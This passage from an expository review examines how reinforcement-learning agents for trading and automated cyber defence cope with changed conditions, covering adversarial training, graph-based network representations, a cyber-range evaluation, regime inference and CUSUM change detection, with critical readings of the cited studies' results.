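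Xia and colleagues hide these shifts from the trading agent because published indicators lag behind the economy, so a real trader doesn't know the current values either. In theory, the agent holds a probability distribution over the true indicators and updates it by Bayes' rule as new market data arrive. In practice, a network with memory reads the data and predicts several quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should stay below with given probabilities. The network is trained to predict a five-day moving average, because training often failed to converge with less suitable targets. Its output, which the study calls a belief about hidden conditions, is therefore closer to a short-term forecast with a measure of uncertainty. The policy takes this forecast as an extra input, and both sides train by a neural-network version of fictitious play.

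The agent chose once a day whether to hold a fund, sell it short or stay out. Xia and colleagues used data on nine exchange-traded funds, training the agent on data up to 2017, validating it on 2018 to 2020 and testing it on 2021 to 2024. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which they calculate without subtracting a risk-free rate. The "random changes" agent used the same generator, with random noise in place of the adversary.

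| Fund | Buy and hold | Standard learned agent | Random changes | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial metals | 0.19 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.86 |
| Gold | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Natural gas | −0.18 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| S&P 500 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Nasdaq 100 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| Smaller US companies | −0.05 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Broad commodities | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
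| Japanese yen | −1.73 | 1.39 | 2.43 | 2.51 |
| British pound | −0.49 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

The full method had a higher Sharpe ratio than all nine baselines and its own stripped-down versions on seven funds. It tied for first on gold and came second on the S&P 500. It had the smallest drawdown on only five funds, and on natural gas it still lost 49% from its peak.

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the adversary, which raised the Sharpe ratio on every fund, by 0.29 on average but by less than 0.1 on three of them. The result for the pound is doubtful because the published return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown of the "random changes" agent are identical to those of an unrelated baseline. Xia and colleagues report that the full method's lead is statistically significant across the nine funds. But their test treats the funds as independent, although three of them track American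 shares, and they don't report how much results vary across training seeds.

They also replaced fictitious play with a method in which each side learns against the other's current policy. The Sharpe ratio fell on all nine funds, and on industrial metals it dropped from 1.86 to 0.37. The two sides may have cycled through the same strategies as they responded to each other, but a single bad training run could produce the same drop.

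Xia and colleagues claim better results in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic. But the March 2020 crash falls in their validation period, so the test data don't include it. Their case study covers the industrial metals fund in 2022, when interest rates and inflation were rising. That market was difficult, but results from it are poor evidence of performance in a sudden crash.

### Attackers with new moves

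*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) trains attackers for the second CAGE challenge and gives them two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and distracts the defender but also stops the attacker's progress there. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

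An attack takes many steps, and the simulator's own reward gives a learning attacker little feedback on its progress. Potteiger and colleagues therefore wrote a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a task into stages and tracks which are complete. Their tree rewards the attacker for flooding at least three machines, then for moving from the user machines to the company's servers, then for reaching the main operational server, and finally for disrupting it repeatedly. The tree omits the first stage in scenarios without flooding.

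They trained these attackers against two defenders. CardiffUni, which won the challenge, has one specialist for B-line and one for Meander and picks between them. KEEP is the learned defender whose performance collapsed when Rice and colleagues altered the attacker's script in the fourth challenge. In the table, success is the share of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the main server. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

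| New actions | Success against CardiffUni | Success against KEEP | KEEP's score | KEEP's score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0% | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| Flooding | 61% | 43% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both | 67% | 63% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

In the first row, B-line and Meander never disrupted the server against CardiffUni, yet a learned attacker with no new actions did so on two-thirds of the steps. The reward design also mattered. Attackers trained on the simulator's own reward disrupted the server on at most 24% of steps against CardiffUni and 15% against KEEP.

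*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced KEEP and claims that it can defend unseen networks from attackers with novel behaviour. The first row supports that claim and the other three contradict it. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP on a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. The learned attacker's success fell to 8% with the stealthy exploit and to zero in the other scenarios, which shows that a good defence was possible. Retraining also raised KEEP's penalties by 19–67% against B-line and by 12–29% against Meander, though never by more than ten points.

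Potteiger and colleagues retrained only KEEP, kept the network the same throughout, and tested the new KEEP against the attacker it had just trained on. They did not train a fresh attacker against it, and fresh attackers had done a lot of damage in the first round, so the results in the last column are probably too optimistic. Their attackers also follow a plan that people wrote into the tree, and a real intruder may follow a different one.

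### One defender copied from two specialists

An agent retrained on one opponent after another can lose older skills that retraining on a mixture would protect. Farooq and Kunz (2025) show this in the same challenge in *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*. They trained one specialist against B-line and another against Meander, then retrained each against the other attacker. Both retrained defenders partly forgot their first opponent. Over 100-step episodes, their combined scores against the two attackers were −151.3 and −198.8, compared with −140.9 and −123.0 for the original specialists.

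Farooq and Kunz's alternative is to train a single model to copy the specialists. They ran each specialist against its own attacker and recorded 10,000 pairs of observation and action. They then shuffled the two sets together and trained the model to predict the action from the observation. They tried three kinds of model: an ordinary neural network, a support vector machine (an older method that draws boundaries between classes) and a variational autoencoder, which first compresses the 52 numbers in each observation to 18. For comparison, they built a defender that identifies the attacker and switches to the matching specialist. Its best version had an error rate of 5%.

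All training took place on one network. Farooq and Kunz then tested the defenders on two rearranged versions of it, one with two user machines moved to the servers' subnet and one with the attacker's entry point moved there.

| Defender | Training network | User machines moved | Entry point moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −140.9 | −148.0 | −133.3 |
| Meander specialist | −123.0 | −132.0 | −136.6 |
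| Switching, 5% errors | −117.6 | −120.1 | −131.7 |
| Copy, neural network | −117.7 | −122.2 | −131.1 |
| Copy, support vector machine | −124.6 | −119.0 | −117.6 |
| Copy, autoencoder | −110.9 | −116.5 | −123.2 |

The autoencoder performed best on the first two networks and the support vector machine on the third. On both rearranged networks, all three copies beat both specialists. Many of the differences against individual attackers were not statistically significant, but the autoencoder's results are good for a single model that works without being given the attacker's identity.

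Farooq and Kunz's description of the result as a generic defender is stronger than their evidence supports. The tests included only the two attackers used in training, B-line and Meander. The number of machines never changed, and moving the two user machines didn't change the route to the main server. The study also omits an obvious comparison with a defender trained by reinforcement learning on a random mix of both attackers from the start, so we can't tell whether copying specialists is better than simply mixing the opponents.

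### Wider ranges and their limits

Adding environments to the training mix can leave a policy mediocre in all of them. In a world that is calm 90% of the time, policy C earns 5.9 when A would earn 9.0, so using C gives up 3.1 for protection that is rarely needed. More training doesn't necessarily help, because a policy that can't tell two environments apart has to act the same way in both. A policy that remembers recent prices or alerts may be able to tell them apart, and can then act like A in one and B in the other.

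Even a wide range of training environments is limited. An adversary searches the range more thoroughly than random draws do, but it can only choose from the options the designer specified. All 19 of Yang and Xu's test markets lie inside the ranges they used for training. Yang and Xu also keep the parameters fixed throughout each episode, as do Chionas and colleagues, so neither group's agents trained through a jump in volatility during an episode.

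Xia and colleagues' adversary can push interest rates to levels that never appeared in the training data. But the generator learned from pre-2018 data how prices respond to interest rates, and it applies the same relationship at the new levels. If shares and bonds normally move in opposite directions in those data, the agent will get little training on crises in which both fall.

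## Representing a network so that a policy survives change

Varied training helps only if the policy can run in the new environment. The usual neural-network defender can't run on a computer network with one more host than it trained on, and it may perform badly if the same hosts are listed in a different order. Both problems come from how the designer represents the network in the policy's input.

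### What breaks when a host joins

An example network has three hosts, listed in the order laptop, file server, database. The sensors supply two alert flags per host, so the policy's input is a list of six numbers. The defender can examine or restore each host, so the output is a list of six scores. If the first layer of the policy's neural network has 256 units, each input position has its own 256 weights, and training adjusts them according to what happened when the value at that position changed.

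When a printer joins the network, the input grows to eight numbers and the output to eight scores, but the policy has no weights for the new positions.

Reordering the hosts is more dangerous because the policy still runs, with no error message. If an inventory update swaps the laptop and the file server, the weights fitted to the laptop process the file server's alerts, and the output that used to restore the laptop takes the file server offline. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the study behind the KEEP defender, measured the effect of reordering in the second CAGE challenge. One of its defenders, which read the hosts in a fixed order, scored about −1,951 after every host's position was shuffled, hardly better than the score of about −1,999 for random actions.

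Designers can pad a network's representation with empty positions for hosts that may arrive later. CAGE Challenge 4 does this for ordinary learned defenders, with 16 positions per subnet. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) expect padding to work poorly across different networks. The same position may hold a laptop in one network and a server in the next, so the policy would have to learn each arrangement separately. Padding also fails once the reserved positions run out.

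### Hosts as a graph

The alternative is to describe the network as a graph, with hosts as nodes and connections as links. The policy applies one small set of weights to every host. A step called message passing updates each host's description with information from its neighbours. The policy then scores the possible actions for each host separately, again with shared weights.

A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the laptop links to the file server and the file server links to the database. Each host starts with a value of 1 if it has an alert and 0 if it doesn't, and in each round of message passing

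new value = 0.6 × own value + 0.4 × average of neighbours' values

The laptop and the file server both have alerts. After one round, the file server's value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.8 and the database's is 0.4. After a second round, the database's value is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. It now reflects the alert on the laptop two links away, so a second round lets the policy detect trouble before it reaches a host.

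Suppose restoring a host with final value h scores 4h − 3 and examining it scores h − 0.5. The table shows the results before and after a printer with no alert joins the file server.

| Host | Value, three hosts | Restore | Examine | Value, four hosts | Restore | Examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| File server | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.28 | 0.18 |
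| Database | 0.56 | −0.76 | 0.06 | 0.53 | −0.87 | 0.03 |
| Printer | – | – | – | 0.53 | −0.87 | 0.03 |

The number of scores rises from six to eight, but the weights (0.6, 0.4 and those in the two scoring rules) stay the same. Restoring the laptop scores highest in both cases. Changing a host's name or its place in the list has no effect, because the calculation uses neither. A real policy works the same way, except that it uses dozens or hundreds of values for each host and learns its weights in training.

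The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the printer and the database get identical scores because they have the same alerts and the same neighbour, although losing the database would be much worse. The designer therefore has to supply each host's type as an input or, as Symes Thompson and colleagues suggest, use a separate set of weights for each type. Second, including the clean printer in the average lowered the file server's value from 0.76 to 0.68, although nothing about the file server had changed. Adding up the neighbours' values would avoid this, but a server with thirty neighbours could then reach values far outside those seen in training. For this reason, the KEEP study used averages or maximums to summarise the whole network.

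A policy does not always need to see the links between hosts. Symes Thompson and colleagues used a transformer, an architecture in which every host exchanges information with every other and training determines how much weight each exchange gets. Their defender saw only whether each host was compromised and how vulnerable it was. They trained three versions in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 hosts respectively. A score of 100 means that the attacker never held a host. On 20-host networks, all three versions averaged between 96.2 and 96.3. On 10-host networks, the version trained on 40 hosts averaged 92.8, close to the 93.8 of the version trained on 10, but its lowest score was 16.1, compared with 91.0 for the other.

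### New addresses on an unchanged network

Renumbering is a milder change than adding a host, since it leaves every machine and connection in place. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* tested how simulated attackers handled renumbering in a network of ten machines and two subnets. To succeed, an attacker had to find certain data and move it out within 100 steps. The attackers that needed training learned on five address layouts. Every attacker, including those that needed no training, then faced a sixth layout.

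| Attacker | Success on the sixth layout |
|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 6% |
| Learned, hand-made features (two versions) | 2% and 3% |
| Learned, text description of the network | 0% |
| Learned, machine roles instead of addresses | 66% |
| Learned, with practice on the sixth layout (two versions) | 40% and 3% |
| Language model choosing every action | 95% |
| Language model with smaller trained models | 52% |

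The attacker that scored zero received a list of numbers that a pretrained language model had produced from a text description of the network's state. Descriptions of identical situations under four address ranges produced four separate clusters of lists, so the addresses influenced the lists more than anything that mattered for the attack. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the study reports this attacker's success rate on the training layouts as 100% in one place and zero in another.

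The role-based attacker replaced each address with a description, such as an internal machine offering a particular service. It was the most successful of the attackers that learned in the simulator, though it needed 331,000 training episodes and a set of human-written translation rules. Its weakness is that when several machines fit one description, it typically picks one at random.

The two attackers with hand-made features succeeded less often than random choice on the sixth layout, which is harder to explain. Their inputs contained no addresses, only quantities such as the number of services on a machine, so this layout should have looked just like the first five. The study treats the result as a failure to generalise, but the training itself may have gone wrong. Even when the researchers trained and tested these attackers on a single layout, the success rate fell from about 50% during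 training to between 25% and 35% once they froze the policy and switched off random exploration.

The language model's 95% measures ability more than robustness to change, because the model had no training on any of the layouts and the sixth was no newer to it than the others. The version with smaller trained models is better evidence of robustness, since it succeeded about as often on the new layout (51.6%) as on a training layout (52.2%). The study had only one held-out layout and one scenario, and the attackers differed in computing power and in how much help their designers gave them.

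### Graph-based defenders in the CAGE challenges

The KEEP study used two rounds of message passing and compared several ways of turning the result into actions. In one, each host's scores depended only on hosts up to two links away. Another added a summary of the whole network to each host's description, so that the policy could compare problems on different hosts. The fixed-order defender whose performance collapsed when its hosts were shuffled also used message passing, but then joined the results into one long list. Graph input therefore doesn't protect a policy against reordering if a later layer depends on each host's position in the list.

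In the second CAGE challenge, the defender with the whole-network summary scored slightly worse on the standard network than the winner, CardiffUni, with a total of −60.1 over six tests against −54.6. But shuffling the hosts changed its score by less than 2%, and adding or removing one host made little difference. Adding eight user machines lowered its score more. Part of that decline must reflect a harder task, because the extra machines gave the attacker many more places to go.

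When one of the company's servers disappeared, the version without the summary rarely defended the user machines and kept concentrating on the servers, probably because it could not compare the two subnets.

For CAGE Challenge 4, the researchers trained five of these defenders, one for each part of the network. The team finished fifth, behind four entries that relied on hand-written rules. The representation protects only against changes in the network, and KEEP's score in this challenge collapsed when Rice and colleagues altered the attacker.

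Dudman and Bull developed TERLA, a set of extensions for existing learned defenders. It uses message passing to reduce a network segment to 70 numbers, however many hosts the segment contains. The policy then picks one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule selects the host. The rule ranks hosts flagged for both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection as most compromised, then those flagged only for a process, then those flagged only for a connection. If several hosts tie, it takes the first.

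Dudman and Bull tested each defender on 100 episodes of CAGE Challenge 4.

| Defender | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| Ordinary learned, with TERLA's training changes | −6,300 | 940 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Ordinary learned | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five segments | −2,048 | 799 |

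The five separate TERLA agents scored no better than ordinary learned defenders, since the 52-point difference is well within the error of either mean. However, they acted on only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for the ordinary defenders. Using one agent everywhere improved the score by a clear margin over these episodes, though Dudman and Bull do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

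A fixed-length policy could not be moved between these segments without padding, because four of them have one subnet and the fifth has three. But the single TERLA agent was tested in the same five segments it had trained in. Its advantage probably came from learning from all five at once, and the test doesn't show how it would perform in an unfamiliar segment. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the short list of actions. Comparing the agent with an ordinary neural network that has the same five actions would help, since the rule that selects the host may account for much of the agent's performance.

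TERLA's score is also about eleven times as far from zero as KEEP's −187 against the unaltered attacker, and both figures come from 500-step episodes of the same challenge. Dudman and Bull point out that the best entries were built specifically to win the competition. One likely reason for the gap is that TERLA doesn't control traffic between zones, while four of KEEP's five defenders concentrated on doing so.

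### Two hours on a cyber range

All these results come from simulators. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues tested a graph-based defender on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The range, which belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency, had real monitoring software, an automated attack tool, and 37 machines running Windows or Linux. In some episodes, simulated staff also exchanged emails and opened files. The researchers found earlier tests of learned defenders on such systems, but all of them used fewer than ten hosts.

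The researchers trained two versions of the defender in a simulator, with varied attackers, entry points and layouts. The simulator reported every attack correctly to the plain version. For the other version, each possible attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of going unreported. An attack step is one type of malicious action against one kind of target, such as trying to exploit a software flaw on a host.

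On the range, the defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 steps in a two-hour episode. It could switch a host off or block its traffic to other subnets, but it could not reverse either action. The two baselines were a simple heuristic, which responded to every alert by acting on the affected host, and doing nothing.

Each host had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost at each step was

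sum of (C + I) over hosts the attacker controls + sum of A over hosts switched off + sum of A/2 over isolated hosts

A staff computer, for example, had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The defender's penalty was 7 points per step while the attacker controlled it, 5 while it was switched off and 2.5 while it was isolated. If an early false alert led a defender to switch it off, the penalty reached nearly 1,200 points by the end of the episode. Three such mistakes added up to a larger penalty than an unopposed attacker caused under one of the two attacker settings.

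Under that setting, called Guided, the attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server. Under the other, Exploratory, it chose targets more randomly and took over many more machines. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations from 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. A return is the negative of the total cost, so higher is better.

| Defender | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, staff | Guided, no staff | Guided, staff |
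|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −11,020 ± 826 | −10,875 ± 546 | −2,904 ± 133 | −2,883 ± 117 |
| Heuristic | −11,586 ± 1,737 | −12,157 ± 1,467 | −4,721 ± 514 | −9,525 ± 929 |
| Learned, plain | −12,422 ± 955 | −14,270 ± 1,181 | −6,307 ± 1,332 | −13,205 ± 1,569 |
| Learned, with alert noise | −7,779 ± 5,723 | −8,597 ± 4,745 | −3,214 ± 429 | −5,812 ± 694 |
| Human operators | – | −2,875 ± 365 | – | −2,956 ± 564 |

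In all four conditions, the agent trained with alert noise beat the heuristic, which beat the plain learned agent. Against Guided, doing nothing beat every automated defender. Against Exploratory, only the noise-trained agent beat doing nothing, and its lead is uncertain because it is about one and a half standard errors, with roughly eight episodes per condition. This agent's results had large standard deviations because it sometimes let the attacker into the staff computers and sometimes kept it out.

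Five people with experience of analysing logs also defended the network, always with simulated staff present. Their costs were far below those of any automated defender. The three who faced Guided did no better on average than doing nothing, though one did better. The two who faced Exploratory had costs almost three-quarters lower than doing nothing. All five worked from the monitoring software's dashboard, while the agents received only the alerts that the researchers had matched to attack steps, so some of the human advantage may come from better information.

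### The price of false alerts

Splitting the costs shows where the automated defenders went wrong. These are the averages with simulated staff present.

| Defender | Exploratory, attack | Exploratory, defence | Guided, attack | Guided, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Learned, plain | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
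| Learned, with alert noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

Against Guided, the plain agent halved the damage, preventing 1,448 points of it, but caused 11,770 points of disruption. The human operators prevented 742 points of damage and caused 815 points of disruption.

To measure the false alerts, Nyberg and colleagues ran the range with no attacker and counted every reported attack step as false. The false alert rate for each attack step averaged 1.7% per time step without simulated staff and 3.3% with them. Over 240 time steps, or two hours, this comes to about four false alerts per attack step without staff and eight with them. Even at the lower rate, a given attack step has less than a 2% chance of producing no false alerts in that time, if false alerts arrive independently. The plain agent had trained in a simulator where every alert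 was true, so it had not learned to hesitate before acting on one.

The graph may have made this worse. The heuristic acts only on the host with the alert, but message passing lets an alert on one host also trigger action against its neighbours. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this is why the plain agent was even more aggressive than the heuristic. Message passing helps a defender get ahead of a real intruder, but it also spreads the effect of a false alarm.

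Training with alert noise reduced the defence cost against Guided by 65% when staff were present. Both learned agents used the same representation, so the reduction came from the noise in training. But the 1% noise rate in training was well below the rates on the range. Training at 3% would be an obvious next test, though an agent that ignores more alerts will also miss more attacks.

Simulated staff roughly doubled the costs of all three active defenders against the Guided attacker. They made much less difference against the Exploratory attacker, which already triggered many alerts by scanning the staff computers.

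The ranking also depends on how much the organisation values data relative to uptime. Against Guided without staff, the noise-trained agent would score the same as doing nothing if attack costs counted for 25% more. With staff, attack costs would have to count for about 3.4 times as much. The score covers only the first two hours, so it leaves out anything an intruder might do with the payroll server later and makes doing nothing look better than it is.

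### From the simulator to the range

The range was a much stronger test of the change from simulated to real alerts than of changes in the network. The layout varied only by the random removal of up to three peripheral hosts. None of these were on Guided's route, and removing them had no significant effect on any defender. The training simulator also used models of the same network. The representation can accept extra hosts, but the experiment didn't add any.

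Much of the difference between the simulator and the range was what Hicks and colleagues call the modelling gap. In the simulator, each attack step appeared directly in the defender's observations. On the range, the researchers had to decide which of the monitoring software's alerts indicated which step. They based these decisions on a week of alerts from the same attack tool and simulated staff, and preferred to include doubtful alerts rather than risk missing an attack. Some of the false alerts therefore came from this choice, and stricter matching might help as much as a better policy. Because of a mistake, one attack step never matched any alert, so the defenders could not detect it.

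Another mistake left the attacker's entry machine without monitoring software. The defenders could not observe that machine or switch it off. In the simulator, they could shut the attacker out completely. Commands also occasionally failed when the monitoring system's queues were full, but the software recorded them as successful.

Nyberg and colleagues found other problems in time to correct them. The first version of the blocking command also cut off the host's alerts, so the defender could no longer observe the machines it isolated. At first, the simulated staff could switch machines back on, which undid the defender's work. The attack tool malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attacks. They discovered the fault only when they ran an episode with no defence and the attack still failed.

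## Adapting while in operation

Robust training, varied environments and graph inputs all prepare an agent before deployment. Once it is running, the agent also collects evidence about its actual environment, which it can use in three ways. It can estimate a hidden parameter, such as the balance between buyers and sellers, and pass the estimate to a fixed policy. It can raise an alarm when incoming data differ from what is normal. It can also continue training, which changes the policy itself. Designers can test a fixed policy in advance at every value of the estimate, but it handles only the kinds of change they anticipated. Continued training can respond to unforeseen changes, but designers cannot test the resulting policy in advance.

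### Inferring the regime

Suppose a market has two regimes. In the buy-heavy regime 70% of incoming orders are to buy, and in the sell-heavy regime 30% are. After each order, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of being in the buy-heavy regime:

P(buy-heavy | order) = P(order | buy-heavy) × P(buy-heavy) / P(order)

An agent that starts at 50% and sees one buy order moves to 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 70%. If regimes never changed, two more buys would take it to 84% and then 93%.

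Regimes change, so the agent also needs a probability of switching between one order and the next, say 2%. Before using the second order, it lowers its belief from 70% to 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 69.2%. The second buy then raises the belief to 84%, and the third to 92%.

The adjustment is small here but matters after a long run of buys. With 2% switching, the belief levels off at 98.5% however many buys arrive, and four sells in a row bring it below 50%. After twenty buys, an agent that assumed a permanent regime would need twenty sells to get back to 50%. If the switching probability is too high, the agent changes its belief too easily. At 20%, the belief never gets above 85%, and it is reversed by two sells in a row, which are common even when buyers dominate.

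### A market maker that tracks order flow

Moret and Lillo tested a more elaborate version of this idea in their simulated order book. In each regime, the next market order (one that trades immediately) has a fixed probability of being a buy. The simulator draws this probability uniformly at random between 0.20 and 0.80, keeps it for about 60 market orders on average, and then draws another. The market maker never observes this schedule.

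One-sided flow hurts a market maker. When most orders are buys, for example, buyers take its asks and leave it short while their buying pushes the price up. The learned agent that kept hitting its inventory limits of eight units long or short had trained only on balanced flow, and its deepest losses came while it was stuck at a limit. Moret and Lillo then trained a second agent on changing regimes and gave it an estimate of the current flow. The table gives final profits over 100 episodes as percentages of the first agent's average profit in balanced flow.

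| Agent | Order flow in the test | Mean profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced flow | Balanced | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on balanced flow | Changing regimes | −39% | 34% |
| Trained on changing regimes, with flow estimate | Changing regimes | 37% | 11% |

The second agent recovered 76 (55%) of the 139 percentage points that the first one lost. Part of the remainder may be impossible for any market maker to recover. The study did not test an agent that knew the true buy probability, which would have shown how much.

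The estimate comes from a filter that averages over every possible starting point for the current regime. For each one, the filter estimates the probability of a buy as (1 + buys)/(2 + orders), counting only orders since that point, so eight buys in ten orders give 9/12 = 0.75. It weights each starting point by how well its estimates predicted the orders that followed, assuming a 1.7% chance that the regime ends between one order and the next. The agent receives the weighted average, the expected age of the regime, and a signal that compares how close its own bid and ask are to the front of their queues.

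Sixty orders provide little data to learn from, so the estimate is useful mainly for large imbalances. Distinguishing a buy share of 0.80 from 0.50 takes about 11 orders at 95% confidence. Distinguishing a share of 0.58, roughly where Moret and Lillo's formula-based strategy starts to lose money, takes about 150, and by then the regime has usually ended.

The study tested the estimate only together with the new training and the queue signal, so the estimate's own contribution is also unclear. The two agents' learning settings differed as well, and the second agent's longer planning could explain a good part of the recovery. The first agent discounted future rewards by 3% per event in the order book, so a reward 23 events ahead counted for half as much as an immediate one. A typical regime lasts roughly 1,800 events, so this discounting gave little weight to later losses on a position the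 agent might be stuck with. The second agent's discount was 0.1% per event, so a reward almost 700 events ahead still counted for half. In a separate test, making the inventory penalty five times as large reduced the first agent's losses without any estimate of the flow.

The second agent did hold up when the regimes differed from those in its training. It stayed profitable on average with mean regime lengths from 15 to 240 orders. Mixing those lengths at random lowered its mean profit by 6%, and making successive regimes more likely to lean the same way lowered it by 16%. Moret and Lillo then trained it further, sampling more often the scenarios in which it did badly. This raised mean profit in the two harder tests by 14% and 17% and cut the standard deviation by a quarter. The retrained agent was also 7–9% more profitable than one given the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen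 scenarios, though this result comes from a single training run. All these profits exclude fees and the cost of closing the final position. The simulated traders also place orders at random, so none of them tries to exploit the market maker.

### Raising an alarm

Inference requires a model of what might change. A change detector can manage with a description of normal conditions and the size of shift worth catching. The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which began in factory quality control in the 1950s. It keeps a running total

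Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. Here xₜ is the latest observation, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions, and m is a margin, usually half the shift one wants to detect. With m = 0.5, the observations 0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.1 give totals of 0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.7 and 3.3. None of the five is remarkable alone, but together they exceed a threshold of 3. To catch falls as well as rises, one runs a second total on −xₜ.

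The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. For independent, normally distributed observations and m = 0.5, the averages are as follows.

| Threshold b | Observations between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

Each step up in the threshold adds two observations of delay and makes false alarms almost three times as rare, which is worthwhile when the shift is this large. But an operator who runs fifty independent detectors at b = 5 will still get a false alarm about every 19 observations. False alarms are more frequent in real data, because volatile days and bursts of security alerts come in clusters, and a cluster can push the total over the threshold when nothing lasting has changed.

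### Why returns are slow evidence

The obvious quantity for a trading agent to monitor is its own profit. Over y years, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y. To count as positive at the one-sided 5% level it has to exceed 1.645/√y, and to do so 80% of the time the true ratio has to be a further 0.842/√y higher. The required number of years is therefore

y = (1.645 + 0.842)² / SR² ≈ 6.2 / SR²

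where SR is the true annual ratio. Telling a ratio of 0.5 from zero takes about 25 years, a ratio of 1 takes about six, and even an excellent ratio of 2 takes 18 months.

CUSUM has the same problem. Suppose it monitors daily returns, with a threshold that allows one false alarm every four years on average. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 loses its edge completely, the alarm comes after about 190 trading days on average, or nine months. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the delay is more than two years, long enough that a false alarm would not be surprising.

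Sinclair, whose simulations showed that one month's return reveals little about a strategy, advises traders to update the probability that their edge still exists rather than try to settle the question, and to trade smaller as that probability falls. It falls slowly. A trader who is 90% sure that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is 2 rather than zero should still be 88% sure after a month with no gain, 77% sure after six months and 55% sure after a year.

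Other quantities reveal changes much faster. A CUSUM on squared daily returns, with the same rate of false alarms, detects a doubling of volatility in about ten trading days. A market maker can detect a change even sooner from how often its quotes trade. If it normally makes 100 trades an hour, that number varies by about 10 by chance, so an hour with 50 trades is strong evidence of a change. An agent can also compare the distribution of its inputs, which may number in the hundreds per observation, with that of the training data.

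These signals are fast because detecting a change in the market is easier than determining whether the policy still works. The policy may cope well with a change they detect. They can also miss changes that matter. If company news stops predicting share prices, as Yang suspected in the tariff shock, the news features themselves may look normal.

### Recognising an unfamiliar market

In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) built an input check into an agent that trades cryptocurrency futures with five-fold leverage. They trained several learners, divided the price history into types of market such as rallies and declines, and kept the most profitable learner for each type. For each type they trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses about 300 market indicators and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar market states well and unfamiliar ones badly.

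In operation, each autoencoder reconstructs the current market state and scores it by the share of reference states that it reconstructed at least as badly. Familiar states score 0.5 on average, while a score of 0.02 means that the autoencoder reconstructed only one in fifty reference states as badly. The system smooths the scores over recent observations and gives control to the learner whose market type scores highest. If even the highest score is below a threshold, a conservative policy takes over. This policy opens no positions and closes an existing one only when that trade's drawdown exceeds 5%.

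The test covered the last six months of two years of data for four coins. The table compares FineFT with the most profitable of twelve other methods on each coin.

| Coin | FineFT, return | FineFT, drawdown | Best-earning alternative, return | Best-earning alternative, drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 84% | 15% | 87% | 35% |
| Bitcoin | 77% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Polkadot | 18% | 22% | 220% | 32% |
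| Ether | 39% | 17% | 49% | 48% |

FineFT earned the most only on Bitcoin, but the alternatives' drawdowns were 1.5 to 3 times as deep. Qin and colleagues claim that FineFT had the lowest risk on all four coins and the highest profit on two, but their results contradict both claims. A risk-averse learner had drawdowns of only 5% on Polkadot and 6% on Ether, though it lost money on both.

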